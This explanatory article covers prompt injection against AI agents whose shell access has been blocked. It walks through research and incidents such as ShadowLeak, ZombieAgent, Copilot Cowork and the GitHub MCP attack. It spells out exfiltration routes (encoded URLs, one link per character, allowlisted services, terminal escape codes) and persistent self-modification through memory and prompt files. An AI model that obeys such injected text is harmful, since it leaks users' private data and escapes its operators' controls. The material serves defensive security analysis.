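# Prompt injection after shell commands are blocked: data theft and self-modification as alternative attacker goals

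## What is an injected goal, and how does it differ from the route it takes?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. An attacker writes text that the model reads during a task and treats as an instruction. The consequences are worst for agents, which are language models that act through tools. An injected instruction can make a chatbot print a wrong answer, but it can make an agent send mail, write files or run commands on a computer.

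An agent works in a loop, for which He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, give a compact notation. At step $t$ the model reads a context

$$H_t = (s, t_u, a_{1:t-1}, o_{1:t-1}).$$

Here $s$ is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or user gives the model before any task. The user's task is $t_u$, the model's earlier actions are $a_{1:t-1}$, and the results of those actions are $o_{1:t-1}$. At each step, the model produces some text and, where the task needs it, one or more tool calls. A tool call is a single request to use a tool, with its arguments (for a mail tool, the recipient and the text). Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the context, and the loop ends at the first step without a tool call. An email that the agent opens therefore becomes part of $o$, in the same stream of text as the system prompt and the user's request.

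Many agents also keep memory, instruction files, skills (stored directions for a kind of job), settings and permissions from one task to the next. Together these make up the agent's state. Parts of it go back into the context when a later task begins, so a sentence the agent saves during one task can steer its work in another.

Suppose an office assistant of this kind reads and sends its user's mail, writes files and keeps a memory. Until last week it could also run shell commands, which are typed commands that operate a computer directly, but the company's administrator blocked them out of concern about prompt injection. The assistant then receives an email from a stranger.

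### Why a model can take a sentence in an email for an order

The name "prompt injection" caught on through Willison's *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), which reported a demonstration by Riley Goodside. Text submitted for translation into French included an instruction to ignore the translation and print a taunt, and the model printed the taunt. An injection is direct when the attacker is the person typing to the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which the attacker does not interact with the agent but puts the text on a web page or in an email that the agent will read. An innocent user's request then brings the text into the context.

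Under the rankings of authority that AI vendors publish, an assistant may use the stranger's email as information but should not follow instructions in it. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) summarised these rankings in *SoK*. Platform and developer prompts rank near the top and user messages in the middle, while tool outputs, web pages and uploaded files have no authority.

However, nothing in the model enforces the ranking. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compared the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers prevent that attack with parameterised queries, which mark the input as data so that the database engine never executes it. A language model has no equivalent, because it predicts the next token (a word or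 piece of a word) from all the text so far. Training it to prioritise some parts of that text makes mistakes less likely but doesn't create a boundary between data and instructions.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how models internally register the source of a text. The software around a model marks each stretch of the context with a tag for its source, such as user or tool. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to read from a model's internal activity which source it registers. They used identical passages under different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tag and not of style. Then they put text in the style of a user's message under the tool tag. In four models the probes still gave "user" a probability of 76% to 88% and "tool" never more than 20%, so the style of the text affected the registered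 source far more than the tag did.

The same team linked this confusion to data theft. They wrapped the same command to leak a file in 212 different framings and made 1,000 attempts on an agent that was summarising web pages. The success rate rose from 2% among attempts where the command registered least as user text to 70% among those where it registered most. The probed models have 20 to 120 billion parameters, and it is not yet known whether the largest commercial models fail in the same way.

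Even a model that tracked sources perfectly would face some hard cases. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a document that includes an instruction to send the completed report to a given address. A user who asks for a summary wants the agent to report that instruction, while a user who asks the agent to carry out the document's instructions wants it to send the report. The text is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from the document alone whether the instruction is an attack.

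### Carrier, wording, goal and tool

The administrator who blocked the shell removed a tool, but may think of this as closing a vector. Strictly, a vector is the route by which the attacker's text reaches the agent, and the email still arrives by that route. People who talk of "blocking a vector" tend to confuse four things that an attacker can change separately.

| Part of the attack | In the office case | A block aimed at this part |
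|---|---|---|
| Carrier | The stranger's email; it could be a web page or a shared file | Keep mail from unknown senders away from the assistant |
| Wording | A polite request, a fake notice from the IT department, text in white on white | Filter out suspicious phrases |
| Injected goal | The stranger receives the user's private mail | Let no private mail reach outsiders, whatever the means |
| Tool | The mail tool, the file-writing tool, formerly the shell | Remove the tool, or restrict its arguments |

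People who build tests for agents have had to separate the attacker's goal from the wording and carrier of the injection. *pikit* (Ying, Wu et al., 2026) lets a tester combine any of 13 ways of wording an injection with any of 16 carriers, from calendar entries to PDF metadata, for any task the attacker wants done. In earlier trials with the same components, successes clustered in a few pairings of wording and carrier, so a result for one email phrased in one way is a poor guide to other pairings.

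*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the attacker's goal separately from the text used to pursue it. An "injection task" states what the attacker wants, for instance that a security code be sent to the attacker's address. A separate function turns that goal into text for a particular place in the data. AgentDojo then checks the state of the simulated mailbox or bank account to determine whether the attacker succeeded, regardless of how the request was worded. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker succeeded. The 629 test cases come from pairing 97 user tasks with only 27 attacker goals.

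Other researchers also separate an injection's goal from its route, but for different purposes. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) sorts injections from real web pages by objective, by the kind of agent they target and by technique. Damianakis and Psounis deliberately catalogue only how attackers construct injected text, not what attackers use it to request. In *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026), McHugh, who works at the security vendor Preamble, separates the attacker's intent from the wording and from the resulting tool call. McHugh recommends labelling attacks by intent, because a model can turn many different sentences into the same action. A list of forbidden phrases covers only some of those sentences, so an attacker can pursue the same intent with others.

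People easily confuse an attack's goal with the tool it uses, because they name attacks after the tool. But one tool can serve several goals. For example, the function an assistant uses to save meeting notes can also overwrite a file of instructions. An attacker who wants private data can also choose among several tools, sending the data out by email, in a web request or in a comment on a public page. The shell serves nearly every goal, since a single command can copy a file to an outside server or rewrite a configuration. This is probably why removing the shell feels like removing the danger.

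Three kinds of injected goal matter most here: running a command on the machine, exfiltration, and self-modification. Exfiltration means moving private data to someone not entitled to it. Self-modification is a lasting change that an agent makes to its own state, such as a new entry in its memory or a looser permission. An attacker may have other goals, such as a payment or a false summary, and the three kinds overlap. Chang and colleagues give an example with two invoices. Text in one invoice tells the agent to send the attacker a copy of that invoice, which is only exfiltration. Text in the other tells the agent to save a rule that every invoice go to the attacker. This is self-modification in the service of exfiltration, and the agent keeps following the rule without a new injection.

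### Knowing the defence, trying again, asking for something else

An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. The word "adaptive" has covered different abilities, two of which He and colleagues name separately in a footnote. A *defense-adaptive* attacker knows how the defence works, which is what machine-learning papers have usually meant by the word. An *iterative-adaptive* attacker tries an attack, watches what the agent does, revises the text and tries again, which is the usual meaning in computer security.

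*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) bases its test on the first ability. Its static attacker knows the tools' names and roughly how the agent behaves. Its adaptive attacker also knows the defence and writes text to get around it. The paper counts only results against the adaptive attacker as evidence of robustness.

The second ability is easier to measure. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models on 1,024 tasks, each with an injection, and allowed up to 64 attempts per task. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4% of tasks, depending on the model. With revision, the success rate rose to 31% for Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% for the other five. More attempts help even against the most robust models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the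 attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the full budget. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) finds that most such attacks follow the same iterative loop, whether an algorithm or a human tester does the revising.

Throughout all this the goal stays where it was. Damianakis and Psounis write the attacker's problem as

$$\sup_{x} \Pr[\text{JUDGE}(R, O) = \text{True}],$$

where $x$ is the injected text, $R$ the model's response and $O$ the attacker's objective. The search runs over texts, and $O$ is fixed before it starts. An attacker who would be content with any goal in some set $G$ has a larger problem to play with:

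$$\max_{O \in G}\ \sup_{x} \Pr[\text{JUDGE}(R, O) = \text{True}].$$

This value can never be lower than the value for any single goal in $G$, and a defence that reduces the chance of achieving one goal to zero does not change the chances for the others. How much the attacker gains depends on what $G$ contains. An attacker who only wants to mine cryptocurrency on the company's server has little use for the user's mail, but one who wants the company's secrets may not care whether they get them through a shell command or a forwarded message.

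Changing the goal is a third way to adapt, and it has no settled name. The closest example in a working system is *MUZZLE* (2026), an automated tool that attacks web agents in tests. When an agent ignores the injected text, the tool rephrases the text and can also move it to another place on the site. Once the tool has achieved the objective or run out of places, it goes on to the next objective on its list. This differs slightly from changing the goal in response to a defence, because the tool works through its list whether or not a defence has stopped an attack.

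The three abilities are independent. A stranger who has heard that the company blocked the shell can pick a different goal and send one email, with no retries. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack, and recommends watching for failed tool calls as an early sign of one. But an injected order that uses only permitted tools may not produce any failed calls, so a defender watching for them could miss it.

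### The stranger's email

The user asks the assistant to summarize the morning's mail. The assistant calls its mail tool, which brings an email from a stranger into the context. Like the attacker in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, the stranger can only put text where the assistant will read it, and cannot see the user's request or the system prompt or access the model. An instruction to run a command would now fail because the assistant has no shell, but the email could contain either of two other instructions.

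One injected goal is to forward the user's future emails to an outside address. To do this, the assistant needs its mail tool and a lasting instruction, either a forwarding rule in the mailbox or a note in its own memory to send a copy each time. The other goal is to change the assistant's own system prompt. Whether an agent can do this depends on where the prompt is stored. In this office, it is stored in an ordinary file, and the assistant can write files.

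In 2023, Greshake and colleagues described how an email could make an assistant gather personal data and mail it out, and how an injection could copy itself into an agent's memory to survive the session. Both instructions rely on things the assistant does every day, sending mail and editing files, with permissions it properly holds. McHugh calls turning those permissions to an attacker's use "capability abuse". The user may still get a good summary of the morning's mail.

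## Why does blocking shell commands leave an attacker other goals?

"Blocking shell commands" can mean removing the shell tool, allowing only the commands on a list, filtering commands by their text, or running them in a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. Each measure acts at one point between the model's output and its effect on the world, so it can stop only what passes through that point.

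The stranger orders the office assistant to forward future mail and to change its own system prompt. The assistant would do both with its mail, memory and file-writing tools, without running a shell command.

### What each block checks

Operators block tools by name. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated*, documentation for a platform that runs personal agents, sorts tools into separate groups for running commands and code, reading and writing files, and handling memory, scheduled jobs and messages. Software outside the model applies the policy, so an email that persuades the model does not restore a denied tool. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, denying the shell tool by name also removes it from the model's context. In both products, denying the command tools leaves the mail and file tools unchanged.

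A list of permitted commands lets the agent keep its shell, but software checks the program named in each command against a list of supposedly harmless ones. This often fails even to block harmful commands. *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes how the firm got three popular agents to run code of an attacker's choice without the human approval they normally require. In each case the agent was allowed to run the program, and the danger came from options that nobody had properly restricted. Trail of Bits calls such lists "fundamentally flawed" without a sandbox and ranks them below purpose-built tools that validate their input.

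A text filter compares the whole command with patterns. Claude Code matches patterns against the command as the model wrote it, and Anthropic cautions that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" because the same program can be started in other ways. Patterns that try to limit a command's arguments, such as one that lets a download program reach only one website, are fragile for the same reason.

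The operating system applies a sandbox's limits to the running process, whatever the command's wording, so they hold even if a command does more than its name suggests. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code also stops commands from writing to the files that hold the agent's settings, skills and scheduled tasks. However, it covers only shell commands. The tools that edit files and fetch web pages run outside it, and so do local MCP servers, which are separate programs that give an agent extra tools. A sandbox rule that stops commands from reading a file does not restrict the file-reading tool. Claude Code has a separate list of protected locations for its file tools, but an administrator who sandboxed only the office assistant's commands would have no such list.

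The administrator could instead put the whole agent inside a container or a virtual machine. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that this confines the file tools and MCP servers too. It also warns that the agent can still change any project folder it can write to, and that any setup with outbound network access can leak data the agent can read. An assistant that sends mail needs some outbound access, so it would still carry that risk.

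For the office assistant, with ordinary mail and file tools and no other protection, the two orders fare as follows.

| Block | What it checks | Forward future mail | Rewrite the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the shell tool | The tool's name | Passes, through the mail or memory tool | Passes, through the file-writing tool |
| Permit only listed commands | The program a command names | Passes, with no command to check | Passes, with no command to check |
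| Filter command text | The wording of a command | Passes, with no text to match | Passes, with no text to match |
| Sandbox the commands | What a running command reaches | Passes, outside the sandbox | Passes, outside the sandbox |
| Sandbox the whole agent | What any part of the agent reaches | Passes if the mail service is reachable | Fails if the prompt file is read-only |

### The argument, premise by premise

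The general argument has three premises:

1. The attacker's text still reaches the model, which may follow it as an instruction.
2. The agent still has rights other than the right to run commands.
3. With those rights, the agent can do something the attacker wants.

It follows that the block removes the goals that need a command, while the injection remains and can serve other goals.

Injected text still reaches the model, because all of these blocks act after the model has read the email. None of them changes how it reads. Ye and colleagues found that models tend to judge the source of a text by its style, and this happens before the model chooses any tool. David C points out that early reports described prompt injection as command execution, although the underlying fault is more general. Anyone who blocks the shell out of concern about prompt injection already accepts that the model may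 follow injected instructions, since otherwise the block would be unnecessary.

Whether an agent has rights beyond running shell commands varies by agent. *How are AI agents used?*, a 2026 study of 177,000 tools published for agents, distinguishes tools that give access to one narrow service from tools that open a general environment, such as a web browser. A shell is general in this sense. But the study notes that an agent can also send an email by itself, and a narrow tool is enough for that.

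An agent without shell access often still has more permissions than the user's task requires. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes between choosing which tools an agent has and deciding whether to allow a particular call with particular arguments. Removing the shell changes only which tools the agent has, so it doesn't restrict who may receive an email. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose the tools, but none of them checks the values in each call against a policy by default. They may reject a malformed account number, but not a well-formed one that belongs to an attacker.

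Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap by giving LangChain a fixed model output containing a call to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's default path carried out the call on a simulated payment system. A separate check, which compared the account with a list the operator had verified, blocked the same call. Developers can add such checks, so the finding applies to LangChain's defaults, not to every product built with it. If the office assistant relies on similar defaults, its mail tool will accept any well-formed address.

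David C's practical test for whether these rights can do harm is to imagine the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. A stranger with the office's mail tool could read and forward the user's correspondence, and one with the file-writing tool could replace the system prompt. An assistant that only looks up public train times and shows them to its user, however, gives an attacker little to steal or change. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the severity of an injection as growing with the authority available to the agent. Removing the shell reduces that authority and therefore the severity, but how much depends on what authority remains.

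The premises show which attacks remain possible, but not how often they succeed. Only experiments can show whether a model is more or less likely to follow an order to forward mail than an order to run a command.

### The confused deputy

Programmers met a related problem before language models existed. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Users could run a shared compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The company had also given the compiler permission to write to files in its home directory so that it could save statistics on its own use. That directory also contained the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the place for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

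According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it. It could not mark which authority it was using for a given write. This made the compiler a deputy that a user could trick into misusing the company's authority.

Hardy objects to the obvious fix, having the compiler check for the name of the billing file, because "That is not the only sensitive file in SYSX", the compiler's home directory. Blocking shell commands has the same weakness. It removes one dangerous capability, but the agent still accepts requests to use the others. At Tymshare, each new piecemeal restriction also broke legitimate programs. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they needed fourteen logical operators.

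Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would write its statistics with a capability from the company and its debugging output with one from the user. A user without a capability for the billing file would have none to pass on. (People who write about agents often use "capability" more loosely, for any tool an agent has.)

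The office assistant resembles the compiler in that it has the user's right to send mail, and a stranger without that right gets it to send mail anyway. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for cases where the user giving the order lacks a right that the agent has, such as when an employee asks an assistant with access to the personnel database for everyone's salary. That definition excludes the stranger's email, because the assistant's user is entitled to read and forward the mail in question. *Silent Egress* (2026) applies the term to injected web content, but notes that the ambiguity is over what the user intended rather than over whom the deputy serves, as in the classical case.

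In Hardy's compiler, the name of the statistics file was part of the program and the name of the debugging file came from the user, so a programmer could attach a different authority to each. A language model doesn't separate the user's wishes from a stranger's in this way. David C therefore calls it "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting what the model can do instead of relying on a fix. David C also passes on a rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing. Under this rule, the assistant would lose its mail and file-writing tools as well as the shell while a stranger's email was in its context.

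That rule limits authority according to who may have influenced the model, whereas blocking the shell limits it regardless of influence. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says that blocking the shell addresses only part of the cause.

### The attacker's best remaining goal

An attacker who knows about the block can choose among the goals that are left. Suppose each goal $g$ has a chance of success $p(g)$ and a value to the attacker $v(g)$, and let $G$ be the set of goals still possible. The attacker's best result per attempt is then

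$$V(G) = \max_{g \in G}\, p(g)\,v(g).$$

The figures in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Injected goal | Chance of success | Value to the attacker | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a command | 5% | 10 | 0.50 |
| Leak mail | 4% | 6 | 0.24 |
| Self-modification | 2% | 8 | 0.16 |

Before the block, the attacker does best by asking for a command, which has an expected gain of 0.50 per attempt. A perfect block reduces the chance of running a command to zero, so the attacker asks for a leak instead, and the best expected gain falls by about half, to 0.24. A test that counted only successful commands would show a fall from 5% to zero, making the block look completely effective.

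Given these figures, it still makes sense to block shell commands first. Blocking leaks alone would change nothing, because the attacker would keep asking for a command. Blocking both would leave the attacker with 0.16.

This result assumes that the attacker changes goals and that the other attacks' chances of success stay the same. An attacker who doesn't know about the block and still asks for a command gets nothing, so the block works completely against anyone who never changes goal. Whether attackers do change goals is an empirical question. The other chances may also change, because an attacker who gives up on commands can put the same effort into refining the request for a leak. If that doubled the leak's chance of success to 8%, the result would be 0.48, almost as good for the attacker as before the block.

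One email can also contain several orders. If combining them didn't lower any order's chance of success and their values added up, the attacker's expected value would be 0.90 before the block and 0.40 after it. The value of self-modification is especially hard to estimate because a standing order keeps working until somebody notices it. If self-modification has a 2% chance of success, any value above 12 would make it the attacker's best choice once commands were blocked.

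### Is the shell most of the danger?

A defender could accept all of this and still argue that blocking the shell provides most of the protection needed, because the shell serves nearly every goal and is therefore the most dangerous tool for an attacker to reach.

If an agent's only tool is a shell, blocking commands also stops it from sending data out or changing files, because it needs a command to do either. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) tested an agent close to this case, which fixes software bugs by running shell commands. They combined 85 attacker goals, including sending files to an outside server and changing sensitive files, with four attack vectors: text added to the task, a malicious tool, a planted script and a poisoned code repository. Without any defence, 99.41% of the 340 attacks took effect.

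Joos and Pradel then denied every request to the operating system or the network that a short fixed policy did not permit. No attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24% of its tasks in runs without an attack, compared with 71.47% when it ran unsupervised. It could not save any changes to the source code, and it solved those few tasks by submitting a fix without first writing it to the repository.

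AgentBouncer itself is less drastic, using a second language model to judge whether each request not covered by the fixed policy is safe and needed for the task. With this judge, 10.59% of attacks succeeded and the agent solved 72.94% of its tasks. One attack tried to read a configuration file and post its contents to an outside server. The judge allowed the reading under three of the four vectors, since reading that file is harmless by itself, but refused the posting under all four. For an agent that works entirely through commands, one checkpoint below the shell can therefore cover theft and file changes as well.

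Blocking shell commands leaves other goals open when an agent has separate tools for mail, files or payments, because those tools do not run through the shell. Mellafe Zuvic tested two inexpensive models as payment assistants, with injected text modelled on business email fraud. Both tried to make an unauthorised payout in all ten trials, using a payment call rather than a shell command. Stronger models resist better on average. In a wider test of 27 models, the cheaper ones attempted the injected action in 60% of trials and the flagship models in 19%. These rates count attempts, because the test blocked any real harm.

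The most powerful tool is not always the most valuable one to a given attacker. Someone who wants the user's mail gains little from a shell on a machine that can't access the mailbox. If an attacker does want a shell, an assistant that can edit its own settings file might be able to restore shell access.

Removing the shell also makes the remaining tools easier to control, a benefit the formula leaves out. A shell command is free text, and Joos and Pradel note that defences built for a fixed set of tools with constrained arguments do not apply to it. A mail tool, by contrast, has a recipient that a rule can check. OpenClaw warns that denying an agent the file-writing tools does not make it read-only if it still has a command tool, since a command can write files too.

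Anthropic describes a similar dependence between a sandbox's network limits and its file limits. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out the user's keys, and without file limits, it could alter the system to regain network access. In the office, limits on the mail and file tools would give little protection while the assistant could still run commands. Blocking commands makes such limits useful, but the administrator has not yet set any.

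## How can an agent leak data, now or later, without a shell command?

Even without its shell, the office assistant could send a stranger the company's correspondence. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let an injection steal data. The agent has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content (text or images that an attacker could have supplied), and it can communicate externally in a way that could send the data out. Running commands isn't one of the conditions, although a shell can give an agent a way to send data out if it has no other.

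The conditions apply to the agent as a whole, so tools that are safe on their own can meet them together. A tool that reads the company's files gives access to private data, and one that fetches web pages brings in untrusted text and can send data out. Willison worries most about users who combine MCP servers from several suppliers, because no supplier controls the combination. A mail account meets all the conditions by itself, because anyone can write to it, it holds years of private messages, and it can send new ones. Fowler (2026) adds in *Agentic Email* that many services reset passwords by email, so a thief who can read the mailbox may get into other accounts.

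Taking away any one condition prevents this kind of theft. Fowler describes an agent with read-only access to mail and no internet connection. It writes draft replies to a file for a person to review. The file is plain text because formatted text could hide instructions from the reviewer. This agent still reads both private mail and strangers' mail, but it can't send anything out itself. It is also far less useful than an assistant that answers mail by itself, though Fowler thinks safety may require this.

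The trifecta is only a test for data theft. An agent that can't send data out can still delete files or rewrite its own instructions on an attacker's orders. The conditions also don't all have to hold at once. An agent with memory can save private data in one conversation and send it out in another, so checking each conversation separately can miss the combination.

### Links, images and lists of permitted sites

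The office assistant has to read private mail, some of it from strangers, so the administrator can only restrict how data leaves. The most obvious route is an email to the attacker, which a rule about recipients can stop. Web requests are harder to control. When a program loads a page or an image, it sends the web address to the server, and the address can have extra text at the end. A request to an attacker's server therefore delivers whatever the agent put into the address, even if no such page exists.

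The agent may make the request itself with a browsing tool. It may also include an image in its answer, and the user's chat window loads that image automatically. If the answer contains a link instead, the data leaves when the user clicks it.

Vendors often respond by allowing requests only to a list of trusted sites. Willison's collection *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"* includes several cases in which a site on the list provided the way out:

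- **Salesforce's Agentforce, September 2025.** The list still included a domain that had expired. Researchers registered it and received customers' details through an image address. Salesforce corrected the list and stopped its agent from producing links to untrusted sites.
- **Superhuman, a mail program, January 2026.** The list allowed images from the Google site that also hosts Google Forms, and a form can record data that arrives in a web address. One injected email sent the contents of dozens of other messages to an attacker's form. Superhuman issued a fix.
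- **Anthropic's Claude Cowork, January 2026.** The list included Anthropic's own service for developers. The security firm PromptArmor got the agent to upload the user's files there under an attacker's account, from which the attacker could collect them.

Such a list restricts which servers the agent can contact, but not who can read the data once it arrives. A large shared service has many account holders, and the attacker could be one of them.

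### A message to the user's own inbox

A rule about recipients can fail even when the only recipient is the user. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is an agent that works across a user's Microsoft 365 files, mail and Teams messages. Microsoft's documentation says it asks for permission before sending an email or posting in Teams. In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reported that Cowork does not ask when the message goes to the user's own account, and that users can't change this.

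PromptArmor put five lines of injected text into an 81-line skill file, the kind of file that people find online and upload. When the user asked what they had worked on that week, the agent loaded the skill, collected download links for the user's recent files and sent the user a Teams message. The message included images from an outside server, with the download links written into the image addresses. When the user opened the message, Teams loaded the images and sent the links to that server. Anyone who has such a link can download the file without logging in.

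The attack worked in all five trials. It also worked when PromptArmor selected Claude Opus 4.7, the more advanced of the two models the agent normally switches between. Opus 4.7 leaked more files because it searched more thoroughly for recent documents.

PromptArmor presents the leak as a design risk rather than a specific bug, and mentions no fix from Microsoft. Administrators can block downloads from SharePoint, where the company keeps its files, but users then can't print or sync those files or open them in Microsoft's desktop apps. If the administrator allowed the office assistant to send messages only to its own user, data might still leak the same way, depending on whether the user's mail program loads outside images.

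### Public places and programs that read the output

An attacker doesn't need a server to receive stolen data if the agent can publish it. GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, offers an MCP server that lets an agent work with a user's repositories (project folders). In an attack that the security firm Invariant Labs published in May 2025, the attacker files an issue (a problem report) containing injected instructions in a public repository. When the user asks the agent to deal with the issue, the agent follows those instructions, reads the user's private repositories and puts what it finds into a pull request (a proposed change) in the public repository, where anyone can read it.

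Every step goes through GitHub, so a list of permitted sites would not block the attack. Chang and colleagues also point out that the malicious steps look like part of the requested job, since an agent resolves an issue by reading code and opening pull requests. They describe no fix. The leak depends on a combination of permissions, because an agent with access only to the public repository would have had nothing private to publish.

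Data can also leave through the program that displays the agent's answer, even if the agent doesn't send a message, make a request or publish anything. Terminals, the windows in which people type commands, interpret certain invisible character sequences as instructions to change a colour or move the cursor. One sequence made Apple's macOS Terminal look up a domain name. Such a lookup reaches a server run by the domain's owner, so private data placed in front of the domain name would reach the owner too.

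The researcher David Leadbeater described this behaviour in 2023. In 2024, Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* showed that a language model could produce the sequence and leak data from its context. Chang and colleagues describe a later version of the attack in which the injected text sits in one cell of a spreadsheet. When the user asks about a particular customer, the model encodes information from other rows in the sequence and includes it in its answer. The Terminal then leaks that information when it processes the sequence.

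The model makes no tool call to send the data, so removing its mail and web tools would not help, and a monitor that watches only tool calls would not detect the leak. Security Arsenal's *macOS Terminal ANSI Escape Code DNS Exfiltration* (2026) reported on 17 July that Apple had patched the Terminal. Embrace The Red also recommends that developers protect their own programs by printing control characters as visible text, so that no terminal acts on them.

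### ShadowLeak, its fix and ZombieAgent

ChatGPT is the clearest example of a vendor closing one leak and leaving another possible. Its Deep Research mode gathers material for reports, and users can connect it to Gmail. In *ShadowLeak* (2025), researchers at the security firm Radware sent an email with instructions a person would not notice, such as white text on a white background. When the user asked for a report on the day's mail, the agent found an employee's name and address in another message. It then sent those details to the researchers' server by opening a web address that contained them.

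Deep Research refused the first versions of the email, which plainly asked it to send personal data to an outside site. When given a suspicious web address, it searched for it online instead of opening it. Radware's researchers found the model fairly easy to persuade and the checks on its tools harder to get past. They revised the email until it worked every time in repeated tests. In the final version, the model encoded the personal data before making the request, and the checks did not recognise it. Radware sells protection against such attacks and doesn't give the number of tests. The success rate indicates what a patient attacker could achieve but doesn't measure how often a first attempt would work.

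The request came from OpenAI's servers, where the agent runs, so the victim's employer could not see it on its own network. Earlier attacks on ChatGPT had used images in the chat window, and OpenAI limited which sites the window could load images from. Radware found no comparable limit on the agent's browsing.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, ChatGPT could still open a web address exactly as given, but OpenAI no longer let it add to the address or otherwise alter it.

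Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026, describes a way around that rule. The attacker supplies a set of complete addresses, each standing for one letter, digit or space. ChatGPT opens them in the order that spells out the private data, and the attacker reads it from the server's records. This doesn't break the rule because ChatGPT never alters an address.

The agent's choice of address carries the information. If the agent picks one of $N$ equally likely addresses, the choice reveals

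$$\log_2 N \text{ bits}.$$

With 26 letters, ten digits and a space, $N$ is 37, and each request reveals up to about 5.2 bits. A twelve-letter name takes twelve requests. The rule against altering addresses slowed the leak from a full name and address per request to one character per request, but it could not stop the leak while the attacker supplied the addresses. Even a single address reveals one bit if the agent opens it only when some private fact is true.

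Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a news report, ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link appears in a well-known public index or the user has typed it into the chat. Unlike the earlier rule, which limited how the agent could change an address, the new rule limits who can supply one. This makes it much harder for an attacker to give the agent a set of addresses to choose from.

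Anthropic's Claude had a similar gap. Its tool for fetching web pages could open only addresses that the user had entered, that a search had returned or that appeared on pages it had already fetched. Willison had praised the ban on addresses that Claude made up as the most protective part of the design. In July 2026, he reported that Ayush Paul had exploited the permission to open links on fetched pages. Paul built a site where Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by following links one letter at a time. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it stopped the tool from following links on pages it had fetched.

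Both vendors closed the route that the researchers had used to get data out. Such fixes are worth making because each one makes a leak slower or harder, but closing one route doesn't show that no others remain.

### An order to forward future mail

All of these leaks can end when the agent finishes its task. But the stranger's order to the office assistant concerns mail that hasn't arrived yet, so something has to store the order and act on it later. A standing order is a stored rule or schedule that keeps working without a new injection. The stranger's order could be stored on the mail server, in the assistant's memory or in a scheduled task, possibly one belonging to a newly created agent.

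Willison's article on the trifecta gives a similar made-up example, in which a stranger asks an assistant to forward its user's password-reset emails and then delete them from the inbox. The version of the office example in which an injected agent creates a forwarding rule on a mail server is also hypothetical, as no public report appears to describe such an attack. However, researchers have demonstrated comparable standing instructions in memory and in scheduled tasks on real products.

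Many mail services let users set a **forwarding rule** that sends a copy of every incoming message to another address. If the assistant's mail tool can change settings as well as read and send messages, a single call can create such a rule. The mail service then forwards every new message itself, even when the assistant isn't running, so anyone monitoring the assistant would see only that one call. But the rule is visible in the mailbox settings, and an administrator may be able to block automatic forwarding to outside addresses.

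This forwarding rule is exfiltration with a lasting effect, not self-modification. Chang and colleagues treat a change to an outside resource as non-modifying unless the injection also changes the agent's own state. The rule changes the mailbox but leaves the assistant's memory, instructions and permissions as they were. A defence that guards only the assistant's memory and instruction files would therefore miss it, but a check on calls that change mail settings could catch it.

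**A rule in the assistant's memory** to copy each email to the stranger counts as self-modification. It leaks mail only if the model reads the rule in a later task, follows it and calls the mail tool. The model may sometimes ignore the rule, and the stranger receives only the mail that the assistant handles.

Repetition makes up for much of this unreliability. Suppose that the model followed the note in only one session out of ten, independently each time. The chance of at least one leak in 20 sessions would still be

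$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%.$$

ZombieAgent included a standing order of this kind. When a user shared the attacker's file with ChatGPT, ChatGPT saved two rules that carried over into new chats. The first was to read a particular email from the attacker every time the user sent a message, and follow the instructions in it. The second was to save any sensitive information the user shared.

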